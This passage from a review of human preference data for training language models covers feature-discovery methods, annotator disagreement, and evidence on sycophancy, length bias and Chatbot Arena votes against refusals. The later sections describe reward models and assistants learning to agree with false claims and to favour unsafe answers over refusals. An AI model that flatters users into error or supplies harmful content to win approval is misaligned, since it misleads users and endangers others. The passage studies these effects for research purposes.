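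Each feature's value can be positive or negative. If a feature tracks bullet points, its value is positive when answer A has more of them, negative when answer B does, and zero when the answers don't differ in that way. Autoencoders usually don't allow negative values, but Movva and colleagues found that this wasted features, because the autoencoder learned two features for the same contrast, one for each answer.

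The list of 32 features is a summary that leaves some out. With 128 features instead of 32, the method found 72 distinct ones in Community Alignment, up from 24. Across all the datasets, however, the longer lists were more repetitive and predicted people's choices no better.

To describe a feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs of answers whose values for that feature are in the top 5% and names the concept that separates the answers in each pair. Repeating this with other pairs gives five candidate descriptions. For each description, a smaller language model judges which answer fits it better in 300 new pairs, recording 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for neither. The description's fidelity is the correlation between these judgements and the feature's values. The method keeps the description with the highest fidelity, and drops the feature if that correlation isn't statistically significant.

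On average, about 20 of the 32 autoencoder features passed, compared with only about five when the researchers used principal components instead. That is a reason for caution about naming the directions in Luo and colleagues' decomposed reward models. But the autoencoder features had an average fidelity of only 0.33, so a description is a rough guide to when a feature is active. Movva and colleagues recommend reading pairs from across a feature's range before relying on its description.

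The last step is a logistic regression for each feature:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + β_j z_j + γℓ)

Here z_j is the value of feature j, in standard deviations, ℓ is the difference in word count between the answers, and α is a constant. People often choose longer answers, so without ℓ, any feature that tends to come with length would seem popular in its own right. The weight β_j is the shared leaning. The researchers also convert it into a change in win rate, which compares the predicted chance of winning for answers with and without the feature at equal length.

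### What the answers allow people to reveal

The steps before the regression identify a dataset's measurable preferences, the features that differ between the answers on offer. The regression then identifies the dataset's expressed preferences, the features that predict which answer people choose. Because the earlier steps don't use people's choices, developers can check the measurable preferences for gaps before they pay anyone to choose between the answers.

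PRISM and Community Alignment show how much the content of people's recorded choices depends on where the answers come from. Participants in both datasets received the same instruction to talk to a model about their values. In PRISM, the answers differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. For example, some replies about abortion give substantive information, while others decline to answer. In Community Alignment, the style is fairly uniform and the answers differ in content, such as luxury or budget recommendations, or practical steps or advice about mindset. This is probably because the model was asked for answers reflecting diverse values in Community Alignment, while each answer in PRISM was sampled independently, without that request.

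Zhang and colleagues found that for everyday prompts, that request raised the share of four-answer sets that included a traditional answer from 15% to 60%, although the request didn't name any values.

They then tested whether a model could learn a preference for traditional values from PRISM's prompts. A judge model replaced the human raters and always chose the more traditional answer, so the preference was clear and uniform. After preference training on PRISM's original answers, a small Llama model gave a more traditional reply than its untrained version in 56% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. When the training answers were instead written to be diverse, the figure was 81%.

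However, deliberately contrasting answers can overstate how much people disagree about ordinary ones. Zhang and colleagues' survey offered three deliberately contrasting answers alongside a model's default reply. Participants picked the default 61% of the time in the United States and 35% of the time in India, with the other countries in between. The main analysis, which found wide differences in values, excludes the cases where participants picked the default.

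### How much of the choices the features explain

Movva and colleagues compared predictions from the 32 features with those of a reward model fine-tuned on the same data. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly drawn pair in which A won gets a higher predicted probability of A winning than a randomly drawn pair in which B won. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The last column of the table shows the features' gain over 0.5 as a share of the reward model's gain.

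| Dataset | 32 features | Full embedding difference | Reward model | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |

The average share is 67%, which is high for four active features per pair, but someone auditing HH-RLHF with these features would miss most of what a reward model learns. Much of that loss occurs before the autoencoder is applied, since even the full embedding difference achieves only about half of the reward model's gain. The embeddings cover only the answers, so the same sentence counts the same way whatever the user asked. Adding terms that combine prompt and answer raised the embeddings' AUC from 0.647 to 0.674 on HH-RLHF, but by less than 0.01 on average across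 the datasets.

Another check used explanations that Community Alignment's annotators had written for their choices, which the method had never used. For 5,000 pairs, a language model judged whether the explanation mentioned any of the four features most active on that pair. It found a match for 60.4% of explanations, compared with 33.3% when the four features were picked at random from the inactive ones.

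This is good evidence that the features describe things people notice, but weaker evidence of what they prefer. The judge was told to ignore direction, so an annotator who praised a discussion of AI would match the feature "does not discuss AI". People would also tend to mention active features whatever decided their choice, because those are the features on which the answers differ most.

### Preferences that reverse between datasets

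In almost every dataset, people favour direct, relevant answers and prefer lists and headings to plain paragraphs. In Community Alignment, writing an answer in prose instead of as a list lowers its win rate by 48 percentage points. Most other preferences appear in only one dataset. PRISM's participants liked a neutral tone on religion and disliked answers that asserted definite opinions, but they also disliked answers that declined to give any opinion on a controversial topic.

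To compare datasets directly, Movva and colleagues had a language model judge the same features in 10,000 pairs from each. Several preferences changed direction:

- Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and Chatbot Arena and lowered it in HH-RLHF.
- An informal, expressive tone was popular on Chatbot Arena, but PRISM's participants disliked it more than any other feature tested.
- Reddit users favoured answers that took a critical stance and stressed harms, while Community Alignment's annotators preferred to avoid them.
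- HH-RLHF's crowdworkers favoured deflecting unethical requests, whereas Chatbot Arena's voters came down heavily against refusals.

Developers often combine such datasets for training. A personalised reward model could represent the opposing preferences along one axis, but each rater normally appears in only one dataset, so the axis might capture differences between Reddit and HH-RLHF rather than between kinds of people. Someone who upvotes a joke on a forum may well want a serious answer from an assistant.

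### A strong preference that misleads

In Community Alignment, mentioning sustainability or eco-friendly options lowers an answer's win rate by 34 points, one of the largest effects in the dataset. The answer pairs suggest that annotators were rejecting environmental advice they hadn't asked for. One user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer urged them to rent or buy second-hand. Another wanted to build a first website, and the losing answer began with the environmental impact of web hosting. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

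The annotators seem to have rejected advice that had little to do with the question. The instruction to write answers with diverse values probably produced this advice. Because the method compares answers without their prompts, it can't distinguish relevant mentions of sustainability from irrelevant ones. A reward model could learn the same association and then give a lower score to environmental advice for someone who had asked for it.

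Movva and colleagues note that their features correlate with choices but may not cause them, and that a model can learn from the correlation either way. An auditor should test an axis on prompts where the environment matters to the question before naming it "dislikes sustainability".

### Inverse Constitutional AI

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method that uses a language model instead of embeddings to explain the choices. In constitutional AI, a language model gives feedback according to a written list of principles, and this method infers the principles from the feedback. A language model reads each pair with the recorded choice and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output". The method clusters similar proposals and keeps one from each cluster. A language model then applies each remaining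 principle to the whole dataset, and the method ranks the principles by their number of correct predictions minus incorrect ones.

Researchers can test the resulting constitution by giving it to a language model and asking the model to reproduce the choices. In one experiment, Findeis and colleagues reversed every choice in a set of human preferences. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed choices on its own and 66% with a constitution derived from other reversed pairs, so the constitution added information that the model's own judgement lacked.

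Findeis and colleagues also found differences between datasets. The principle of preferring the answer that "emphasizes neutrality over providing information" matched the recorded choice in 58% of the pairs it applied to in PRISM and 41% in Chatbot Arena. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), an open-source toolkit, measures the personality traits that these two datasets and others encourage.

Movva and colleagues compared the methods by testing the top ten features from each on five datasets, using regressions that controlled for length. Of the 50 features from each method, 43 from their own predicted choices significantly, compared with 28 from Inverse Constitutional AI. When both sets were in the same regression, the counts fell to 34 and 21. Inverse Constitutional AI did not find the dislike of sustainability in Community Alignment or the preference for headings and lists on Chatbot Arena. Its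 principles were broader, such as answering the question with specifics. But it did better on one safety dataset. Each method found significant features that the other lacked, so an auditor could reasonably use both.

Inverse Constitutional AI can also produce a constitution for one person. Findeis and colleagues did this for two Chatbot Arena users with contrasting preferences, who had made 9 and 12 choices. Each constitution helped a language model reproduce the choices of the user it was written for, but not the other user's. There were too few choices to hold any back for testing, so three principles may have fitted only these examples. The researchers also warn that several constitutions can explain the same data equally well, and that none shows how a person decided.

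### A separate slope for each annotator

All these results describe what a whole dataset's raters favour. To measure disagreement, Movva and colleagues let the weight on a feature vary between annotators:

P(annotator a chooses A) = σ(α + β_ja z_j + γℓ), where β_ja ~ N(β_j, τ_j²)

Here τ_j is the standard deviation of the annotators' weights around the average β_j, so the spread is τ_j². The analysis fits a regression for each annotator, then pools the estimates in a way that allows for the error in each one. Otherwise, chance differences between people with few recorded choices would look like differences in taste. Of the datasets, only Community Alignment had enough choices per person for this.

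These are the five most divisive features and two of the least divisive. The last column is the share of annotators whose weight would have the opposite sign to the average weight, assuming the weights follow a normal distribution.

| Feature | Average weight | Standard deviation | Opposite sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 18% |
| Drafted text without an outline or template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
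| Practical suggestions without ethical or political reframing | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |
| Outdoor activities | −0.02 | 0.07 | 39% |
| No mention of food | 0.02 | 0.07 | 39% |

Annotators differ most in the weight they give to paragraphs versus lists, which has nearly four times the variance of the next feature. If two answers are otherwise equally good but A is one standard deviation further towards prose, an annotator with the average weight would choose A 41% of the time. Annotators whose weight is one standard deviation below or above the average would choose it 31% or 51% of the time, respectively. An ordinary reward model trained on these choices would favour lists for everybody, including the estimated 18% who prefer paragraphs.

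The annotators split most evenly over outdoor activities, but hardly any annotator's choices depend on that feature, so the share with the opposite sign doesn't measure how divisive a feature is.

The ranking of features by spread is similar across different groups of people. Movva and colleagues randomly split annotators with at least 200 comparisons each into two halves and estimated the spread of every feature in each half. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.77.

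The regression gives everyone the same weight on length, so it can't detect disagreement about length itself. It also has no term for the prompt, so where annotators wrote their own prompts, differences in topic can look like differences in taste. A researcher could repeat the estimate on only the 2,582 prompts in the dataset that at least ten people judged.

### Differences between groups

Community Alignment also records annotators' country, age, gender, education and politics. For each feature, Movva and colleagues tested whether giving every group its own weight fitted the choices significantly better than one weight for everyone. It did for these:

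| Characteristic | Features with different weights |
|---|---|
| Country | Drafts without a template, cautious and traditional choices, gradual preparation, sustainability, technology |
| Gender | Prose or lists, well-being and relaxation |
| Politics | Cultural or spiritual reflections, sustainability, community ties, technology, food |
| Education | Prose or lists, practical suggestions, cultural or spiritual reflections, technology |
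| Age | Prose or lists |

The published results give only p-values, so they don't show which groups like a feature more or by how much. Some of the differences must be small, because food is on the list for politics even though it is one of the features on which individual annotators differ least. The regressions also treat each choice as independent, so a few prolific annotators with unusual tastes could make a whole group look different.

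The country results probably compare mainly the United States with India, because the analysis excluded non-English prompts and annotators in France, Italy and Brazil worked in their own languages.

Preferences about sustainability differ by politics, even though people seem to dislike sustainability advice mostly because it is irrelevant. Everyone may find the advice off-topic, with their politics affecting how much it bothers them. A sustainability axis could then track political views, even though its name suggests a taste in recommendations.

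Group membership is a poor substitute for a person's own weights. Zhang and colleagues found that the wide range of secular and traditional preferences was much the same in all five countries they surveyed. They suggest this is because the prompts were everyday requests rather than political questions.

### Taste, inconsistency or a different question

Annotators' choices may differ for reasons other than taste. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people asked for a judgement often have no settled view, and either answer anyway or form a view on the spot. Removing the least consistent annotators from the study's data changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

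Inconsistency alone can create spread. If two people have the same taste but one of them often clicks at random, that person's estimated weights will all be closer to zero. The effect is largest for features with a strong average weight. The estimates fit this pattern, since the five most divisive features have average weights of at least 0.25 in either direction, while the five least divisive have averages of 0.07 or less. The spread for practical suggestions could therefore come largely from annotators who all like them but choose with different amounts of care. But random clicking can't turn a dislike into a liking, so it is a less convincing explanation for paragraphs versus lists, where the standard deviation exceeds the average. A count of annotators who reliably choose paragraphs would be better evidence than the 18% inferred from a fitted curve.

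Annotators may also interpret the same question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each person may answer consistently, so asking them again wouldn't reveal the misunderstanding. Personalisation would then treat different readings of a badly worded instruction as differences in values. Community Alignment reduced this risk by telling annotators to rely only on their own opinions and preferences.

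*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) offers independent evidence that people differ stably in how much weight they give several concrete features of an answer, above all length. It analyses how 1,396 PRISM participants rated 29,347 answers, comparing only answers that the same person had received to the same prompt. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in written feedback, even in earlier conversations, gave length less weight. How participants had ranked broad qualities such as factuality and creativity in the initial survey didn't predict how much weight they gave length.

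But with a median of six conversations per person, Chen and colleagues could not estimate individual weights well. Adding personal information improved the prediction of new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, whereas a better model of the average participant improved it by 1.11 points. This is hard to reconcile with the ten-point gain that Bose and colleagues reported for LoRe on PRISM. LoRe's axes come from a reward model's internal activity and may capture tastes that simple text features miss. The gain may also be partly due to comparing LoRe with a weak unpersonalised model. Chen and colleagues cite a follow-up study that supports their smaller estimate. Researchers recruited 530 of the PRISM participants again two years later and found that training on a person's own choices gave only marginal gains over training on everyone's.

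## How much is flattery, length or tolerance for harm?

A preference for flattery, padding or harmful content is more troubling than a preference for lists over paragraphs. Each of these three preferences could be a leaning that users share, an axis on which they differ, or both. Most of the published evidence concerns only the shared leaning, because most studies average over raters.

### Was the agreement warranted?

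Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta found gaps in agreeableness between preferred and rejected answers of 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. These gaps don't necessarily reflect a taste for flattery, because sometimes the user is right, as when they say that the Earth orbits the Sun. The researchers therefore count agreement as sycophantic only when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance.

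Their grader, a language model, first labels each claim the user makes as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, unverifiable, or a matter of faith or values. It then rates how the answer responds to the claim on a seven-point scale, from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). The gaps above compare answers on that scale. Combining the label and the rating gives a separate measure, inappropriate agreement, which counts answers that fail to challenge a claim when they should. Three of the researchers labelled 299 answers for inappropriate agreement, and the grader matched the majority label on 92% of them. All 24 mismatches were false positives, so the grader probably overstates how common inappropriate agreement is.

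The table shows how the gap in agreeableness, in percentage points, depends on what the user claimed.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
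| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Raters in HH-RLHF favoured agreement much more when a claim was valid than when it was an invalid moral claim, while Chatbot Arena's voters did the opposite. In one of the researchers' test cases, a tenant whose landlord ignored black mould plans to use several accounts to ruin the landlord's ratings. A sycophantic answer goes along with the plan, while a good one sympathises and recommends a single honest review.

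The +23.4 gap in Chatbot Arena is too large to be chance, but the −2.3 in Community Alignment may not differ from zero. The researchers reported any category with more than 100 comparisons, and a gap based on about 100 has a standard error of 5 to 7 points. The −2.3 also combines gaps in opposite directions. Among American annotators in Community Alignment, the gap was +10.1 for false factual claims and −14.2 for users' contested claims about themselves.

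The overall gap was also positive in all three datasets with each of two other language models as the grader. But any two of the three graders gave the same verdict on which answer was more agreeable, counting a tie as a verdict, for only 54% to 61% of pairs.

The gaps in inappropriate agreement are much smaller. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer alone agreed inappropriately in 10.9% of comparisons and the rejected answer alone in 8.8%, a gap of about 2 points. The gap was 2.3 points in HH-RLHF and 0.1 in Community Alignment. Raters also disliked answers that challenged a claim they should have accepted. Preferred answers did this less often than rejected ones, by 4.1 points in Chatbot Arena, 2.5 in HH-RLHF and 0.7 in Community Alignment. Part of the raters' preference for agreeable answers may therefore be a reasonable dislike of wrong corrections.

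These results narrow an earlier claim that human feedback trains models to flatter. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) fitted a logistic regression to choices from HH-RLHF's helpfulness data, using 23 features of the answers. The regression predicted held-out choices with 71.3% accuracy, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Other things being equal, an answer was more likely to be chosen if it matched the user's beliefs, but also if it was truthful.

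Both studies find that HH-RLHF's raters lean towards agreement, though the newer one also finds that much of this agreement was deserved. A reward model could still learn from deserved agreement that agreeing is good in general, and then reward agreement with false claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't train reward models on the data to test it.

### How a small lean can grow

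Even a weak preference for agreement can change a language model's behaviour a great deal. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. Ideal reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model gives each answer the probability

π_β(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · e^(β r(x, y))

where π_base is the starting model, r is the reward, and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose a user states something false and the starting model agrees 30% of the time. Agreeing adds 0.2 to the reward, which corresponds to raters choosing the agreeing answer 55% of the time, and the answers are otherwise equally good. The share of answers that agree then depends on β:

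| β | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 30% |
| 1 | 34% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 10 | 76% |

Best-of-n has the same effect. In this example, it returns an agreeing answer whenever at least one of the n candidates agrees, which happens 76% of the time with four candidates and 99.7% with 16. Real answers also differ in accuracy, clarity and other qualities, so agreement alone would usually have a weaker effect.

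Shapira and colleagues prove that light optimisation increases agreement with false claims if the starting model's answers that agree with the user have a higher average reward than its corrections. Under heavy optimisation, the few highest-scoring answers matter more than the average, so a handful of very well-written flattering replies can increase agreement even if corrections score higher on average. The effect also depends on how unsure the starting model is. If it almost always corrects the claim, there is little agreement to amplify.

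In a personalised model, r differs between users, so optimisation can also widen the differences between them. Suppose agreement adds 0.2 to one user's reward and subtracts 0.2 from another's. The two users would make similar choices, with the first picking the agreeing answer 55% of the time and the second 45%. But at β = 5, a language model trained on the first user's reward would agree with the false claim 54% of the time, and one trained on the second's would agree 14% of the time.

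### Do people want different amounts of flattery?

The clearest sign that people differ in how much affirmation they want comes from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 500 American adults briefly discussed a personal situation with three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o. One affirmed the participant's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the affirming version and 45.4% chose one of the others. People who chose the affirming version were more likely to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

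The different reasons suggest that people wanted different things from the conversation. But each person chose only once, and the split would be the same if everyone had a 54.6% chance of choosing the affirming version on any given day. Asking the same people again about another situation would show how much of the split comes from stable differences between them.

Other experiments measure only the average effect. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than other answers. None of the participant traits tested significantly changed the size of this effect, which suggests that people share this preference. However, a review, *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), cites earlier work in which women often rated flattering feedback more positively than men did. Neither result shows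 how much people with the same traits differ.

How much people want agreement also varies between conversations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader judged from each user's tone how open they were to criticism. When the user's claim was valid, Chatbot Arena's voters preferred the more agreeable answer by 21.8 points if the user seemed closed to criticism and by 13.4 if the user seemed open. When the claim was invalid and the user seemed open, voters preferred the less agreeable answer by 3.5 points. The same person might welcome criticism of a spreadsheet but resent it about a divorce, so a single personal weight on flattery could be wrong in both conversations.

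People don't always welcome more flattery. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave each of about 400 participants one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The versions differed only in their instructions, and the baseline had none about personality. Participants either discussed policy questions or got feedback on emails they had written.

| Version | Agrees with users' stated views | Accuracy under pressure from the user |
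|---|---|---|
| Objective | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| Baseline | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 89.5% | 8.7% |

The figures come from benchmarks, and the fourth version was a milder sycophantic one. Participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. But they didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly above the baseline, which already agreed with users most of the time. They seem to have minded contradiction more than they enjoyed extra agreement. However, each task had only about 50 people per version, so the study could have missed small differences. If this pattern holds generally, an axis whose score rises with every added compliment would misrepresent what people like. An auditor should test such an axis at several levels of flattery.

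Flattery may also not be a single axis. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates agreement with a false claim from exaggerated praise. If a user says that 18 − 12 = 5, a model can accept the 5 without complimenting the user, or it can call the user fantastic and still give the right answer. Someone could enjoy the praise but be angry about the wrong answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured agreement, whereas Naveed and Fain's sycophantic versions also offered validation, so the two studies' results may reflect different preferences.

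None of these studies estimates how much the weight on flattery varies between people. The closest evidence comes from Community Alignment, where Movva and colleagues estimated separate weights for each annotator. Optimistic answers that leave out criticism had a win rate 12 points higher, but this feature was not among the five on which annotators differed most. Researchers have therefore measured a shared preference for flattery, but have only suggestive evidence of how much people differ.

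### Flattery without a flattery axis

A personalised assistant can become more sycophantic even if its reward model has no axis for flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages for invented users, each written to draw the assistant into endorsing a claim that it shouldn't simply accept. They sent the messages to 14 language models, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. When the user's own profile came directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another user's profile made little difference, so adding just any profile didn't explain the increase.

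The effect shrank to between 2.4 and 3.5 points when a conversation of about 32,000 tokens (word fragments) separated the profile from the message. It is probably also smaller for real users, because their preferences are less obvious than those of invented users. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also linked stored user profiles to more agreement, but found no increase in GPT 5.1.

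These experiments did not change any reward or any user's weights. An auditor who finds no flattery axis, or finds one and sets its weight to zero, still has to test the finished assistant with users' profiles in place.

Language models that act as judges are another possible source of flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, the researchers trained one copy of a small Llama model to satisfy a judge following the instructions, and another to satisfy a judge following instructions that favoured the opposite. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% in the models trained on the values and 36.9%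 in those trained on the opposites.

This difference of 3 points comes from 20 values that the researchers picked because they seemed likely to encourage agreement. Another 20 values, chosen at random, moved the rate in both directions, so the difference doesn't apply to values in general. It still matters for reward models whose axes come from a language model's ratings, because an axis named "supportiveness" could reward agreement with false claims even if no human rater had preferred such agreement.

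### Lists, jargon and vague answers

The most direct evidence on length and style comes from experiments that edit answers. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models favour length, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness more than people do. For each feature, GPT-4o wrote two versions of an answer to each of 100 questions, one with the feature exaggerated. They used Reber and colleagues' double rewriting so that both versions went through the same clean-up. Four open reward models scored the versions, three commercial language models judged them, and three people voted on each pair.

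The reward models favoured the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version in 60.1%. People chose the list about as often, and the models disagreed with the human majority on only about 13% of these pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with the majority on more than half of pairs, so their bias towards jargon and vague answers is largely an error.

The result for flattery is harder to interpret. People chose the flattering version about half the time, compared with 75% to 85% for the commercial judges. The reward models scored it higher nearly as often as people chose it, but disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of pairs, so they must have favoured flattery on different pairs. A human rate of about 50% could mean that people hardly care about flattery, that some like it and others dislike it, or that their preference depends on the question.

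A majority vote of three people also hides minority preferences. Suppose 30% of readers always prefer the shorter version and the rest always prefer the longer one. A majority of three randomly chosen readers would favour the longer version 78% of the time, which makes the preference look more widely shared than it is. Bharadwaj and colleagues' results are therefore evidence about the preferences people share, but they don't measure how much people differ.

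Part of the reward models' bias seems to come from small imbalances in their training data, which the models apparently amplified. When only one answer in a training pair contained a list, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Across the edited pairs, the presence of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

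To correct this, the researchers added training pairs in which the rejected answer had an exaggerated version of the feature. The share of pairs on which the reward models contradicted people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models had already been choosing lists as often as people did, and flattery slightly less often, so the extra training made them choose both too rarely. Training a reward model against a trait can therefore make it less accurate about people's preferences, even if a developer has good reasons not to reward that trait.

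### Which features preference training strengthens

In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) studied how preference training changes a language model internally. They froze two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and trained only a small adapter that could turn the models' sparse-autoencoder features up or down. A language model used the features' descriptions to identify "style" features, which concern things like formatting and punctuation, and "alignment" features, which concern ideas such as ethics, safety and honesty. The researchers then switched off the adapter's changes to each group and measured how much the preference loss rose.

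| | 2-billion model | 9-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the share of active features that are about style | +155% | +256% |
| Change in the share that are about alignment | −44% | −54% |
| Loss with the full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Loss without its changes to alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Loss without its changes to style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |

The adapter relied mostly on style to satisfy the recorded preferences. Ferrao and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to use presentation as a stand-in for quality. When they trained new adapters that couldn't adjust the style features, scores on a truthfulness test rose from 56.1 to 60.1 for the smaller model and from 62.1 to 62.8 for the larger one.

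This result is weak evidence about human taste. The preferences came from UltraFeedback, where a language model rated the responses. Because the dataset has no individual raters, the experiment also can't show whether people differ over style. Some of the strengthened "style" features concern punctuation in code, which few readers of a chat reply would notice. The adapter also damaged the models' writing so badly that the larger model's win rate on a standard writing benchmark fell from 34.7% to 0.2%. It may have lowered the loss through formatting tricks that don't produce answers anyone would like.

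### When is length a taste?

A reader may choose a longer answer because it contains more of what they need, because they take length as a sign of care and don't check the content, or because they enjoy a full, unhurried explanation. Only the last reason is a taste for length itself, but all three look the same in a record of choices.

Suppose a user cares only about information, with a weight of 1, and that every extra 100 words in the training data adds half a unit of information. A reward model that tracks only length would predict this user's choices fairly well by adding 0.5 to the reward for every 100 words. If two answers contain the same information but one has 200 words of padding, the model scores the padded answer 1 point higher and predicts that the user will choose it 73% of the time. Best-of-n would keep choosing the padded answer, even though the user gains nothing from the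 padding and may well find it annoying.

Edited pairs can separate these readers, especially if some pairs vary only the length and others vary only the information.

| Reader | Padded answer or concise answer | Same length, more or less information |
|---|---|---|
| Wants information | Is indifferent or picks the concise one | Picks the more informative one |
| Takes length as a sign of quality | Picks the padded one, but not after checking what it adds | Often misses the difference |
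| Enjoys long answers | Picks the padded one even after checking | May pick either |

Bharadwaj and colleagues' length edits pad the text. In one, a sentence listing three benefits of exercise grows to several times its length, mostly through wordier phrasing. Length was also one of the two features on which the commercial judges differed most from people. A reward model trained on such judges' ratings would probably overvalue length, whatever its users wanted.

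Some evidence suggests that people also differ in how long they want answers to be. Some of the PRISM participants in Chen and colleagues' analysis had asked for shorter answers, which they would have had little reason to do if they only used length as a sign of quality. But neither that analysis nor Movva and colleagues' regressions reliably estimated how much people differ, so for length, too, researchers have mainly measured the preference people share.

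Both quantities are available for lists and paragraphs, the feature on which Community Alignment's annotators differ most. Movva and colleagues also checked that these differences help predict new choices by giving each annotator a personal weight on this feature, learned from up to 16 of the annotator's conversations, and keeping everything else the same for all annotators. Accuracy on each annotator's other conversations, measured by AUC, rose by up to 1.1 percentage points, which is a small gain but came from a single weight with an obvious meaning.

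### Votes against refusals

Tolerance for harm appears most strongly in Chatbot Arena. Movva and colleagues found that refusing a request lowers an answer's win rate by 31 points, the largest effect of any feature in that dataset. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, one answer correctly refused a toxic request while the other often supplied unsafe content, and voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer. Avoiding sexual or intimate descriptions also lowered the win rate by 14 points.

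A reward model trained on these votes learns to prefer unsafe answers. Movva and colleagues trained one from a small Llama model and tested it on a benchmark's safety questions, where guessing gives 25%. It scored 8.9%. They then swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the training pairs with the strongest refusal feature. After 1,000 swaps, a newly trained model scored 46.2%. Its accuracy on the benchmark's other subjects, such as mathematics and following instructions, didn't change significantly.

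These few labels had a surprising amount of influence, but the corrected model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. Swapping labels also assumes that the original votes were mistaken. That is reasonable where the refused request was toxic, but the refusals further down the list may have been needless, and voters may have been right to reject them. Before swapping more labels, a developer should check that the model hasn't started to favour refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

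The same votes also affect how developers compare language models, because Chatbot Arena ranks models by their wins. When Movva and colleagues applied the swaps to the rankings, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 rating points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, enough to raise its chance of beating a previously equal opponent from 50% to 66%.

### Harmful taste, irritation or who votes

The voters may have been annoyed by refusals, which give the person who asked nothing to use, whatever the request was. PRISM's participants also marked answers down by 14 points for declining to give an opinion on a controversial topic, which need not reflect any tolerance for harm.

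Irritation with refusals can't fully explain the preference for sexual content, however. When Movva and colleagues removed every pair in which either answer explicitly refused, about 9% of the dataset, the preference didn't change. This suggests that voters have a taste for sexual content, but an adult who wants explicit fiction isn't necessarily willing to accept instructions for a crime. The result doesn't show whether voters want dangerous help or only dislike refusals.

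Who votes and what they ask for probably matter too. Visitors to Chatbot Arena write their own prompts, so the people who vote on answers to a toxic request are the ones who made it. Some may want the content, while others may be testing how easily a model gives in and vote for the one that does. Most users never make such requests, so the dataset doesn't record which answers they would prefer. In HH-RLHF, where paid crowdworkers chose between answers, engaging with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing lowered an answer's win rate by 14 points. The prompts and instructions also differed, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference is due to who voted.

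Chatbot Arena's voters lean strongly against refusals as a group, but these results don't measure how much individuals differ in their tolerance for harm. Even with a 31-point effect, the refusing answer gets roughly a third of the votes when both answers are the same length. Those votes could come from a cautious minority, or from voters who usually reject refusals but accept them for more harmful requests. To measure individual differences, researchers could show the same refused requests to a broad sample of people who didn't write them, including some requests that a model had no good reason to refuse. People who reject only the needless refusals want a more useful assistant, while those who also reject the justified ones are more tolerant of harm.

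## What do reward-model benchmarks say about the axes?

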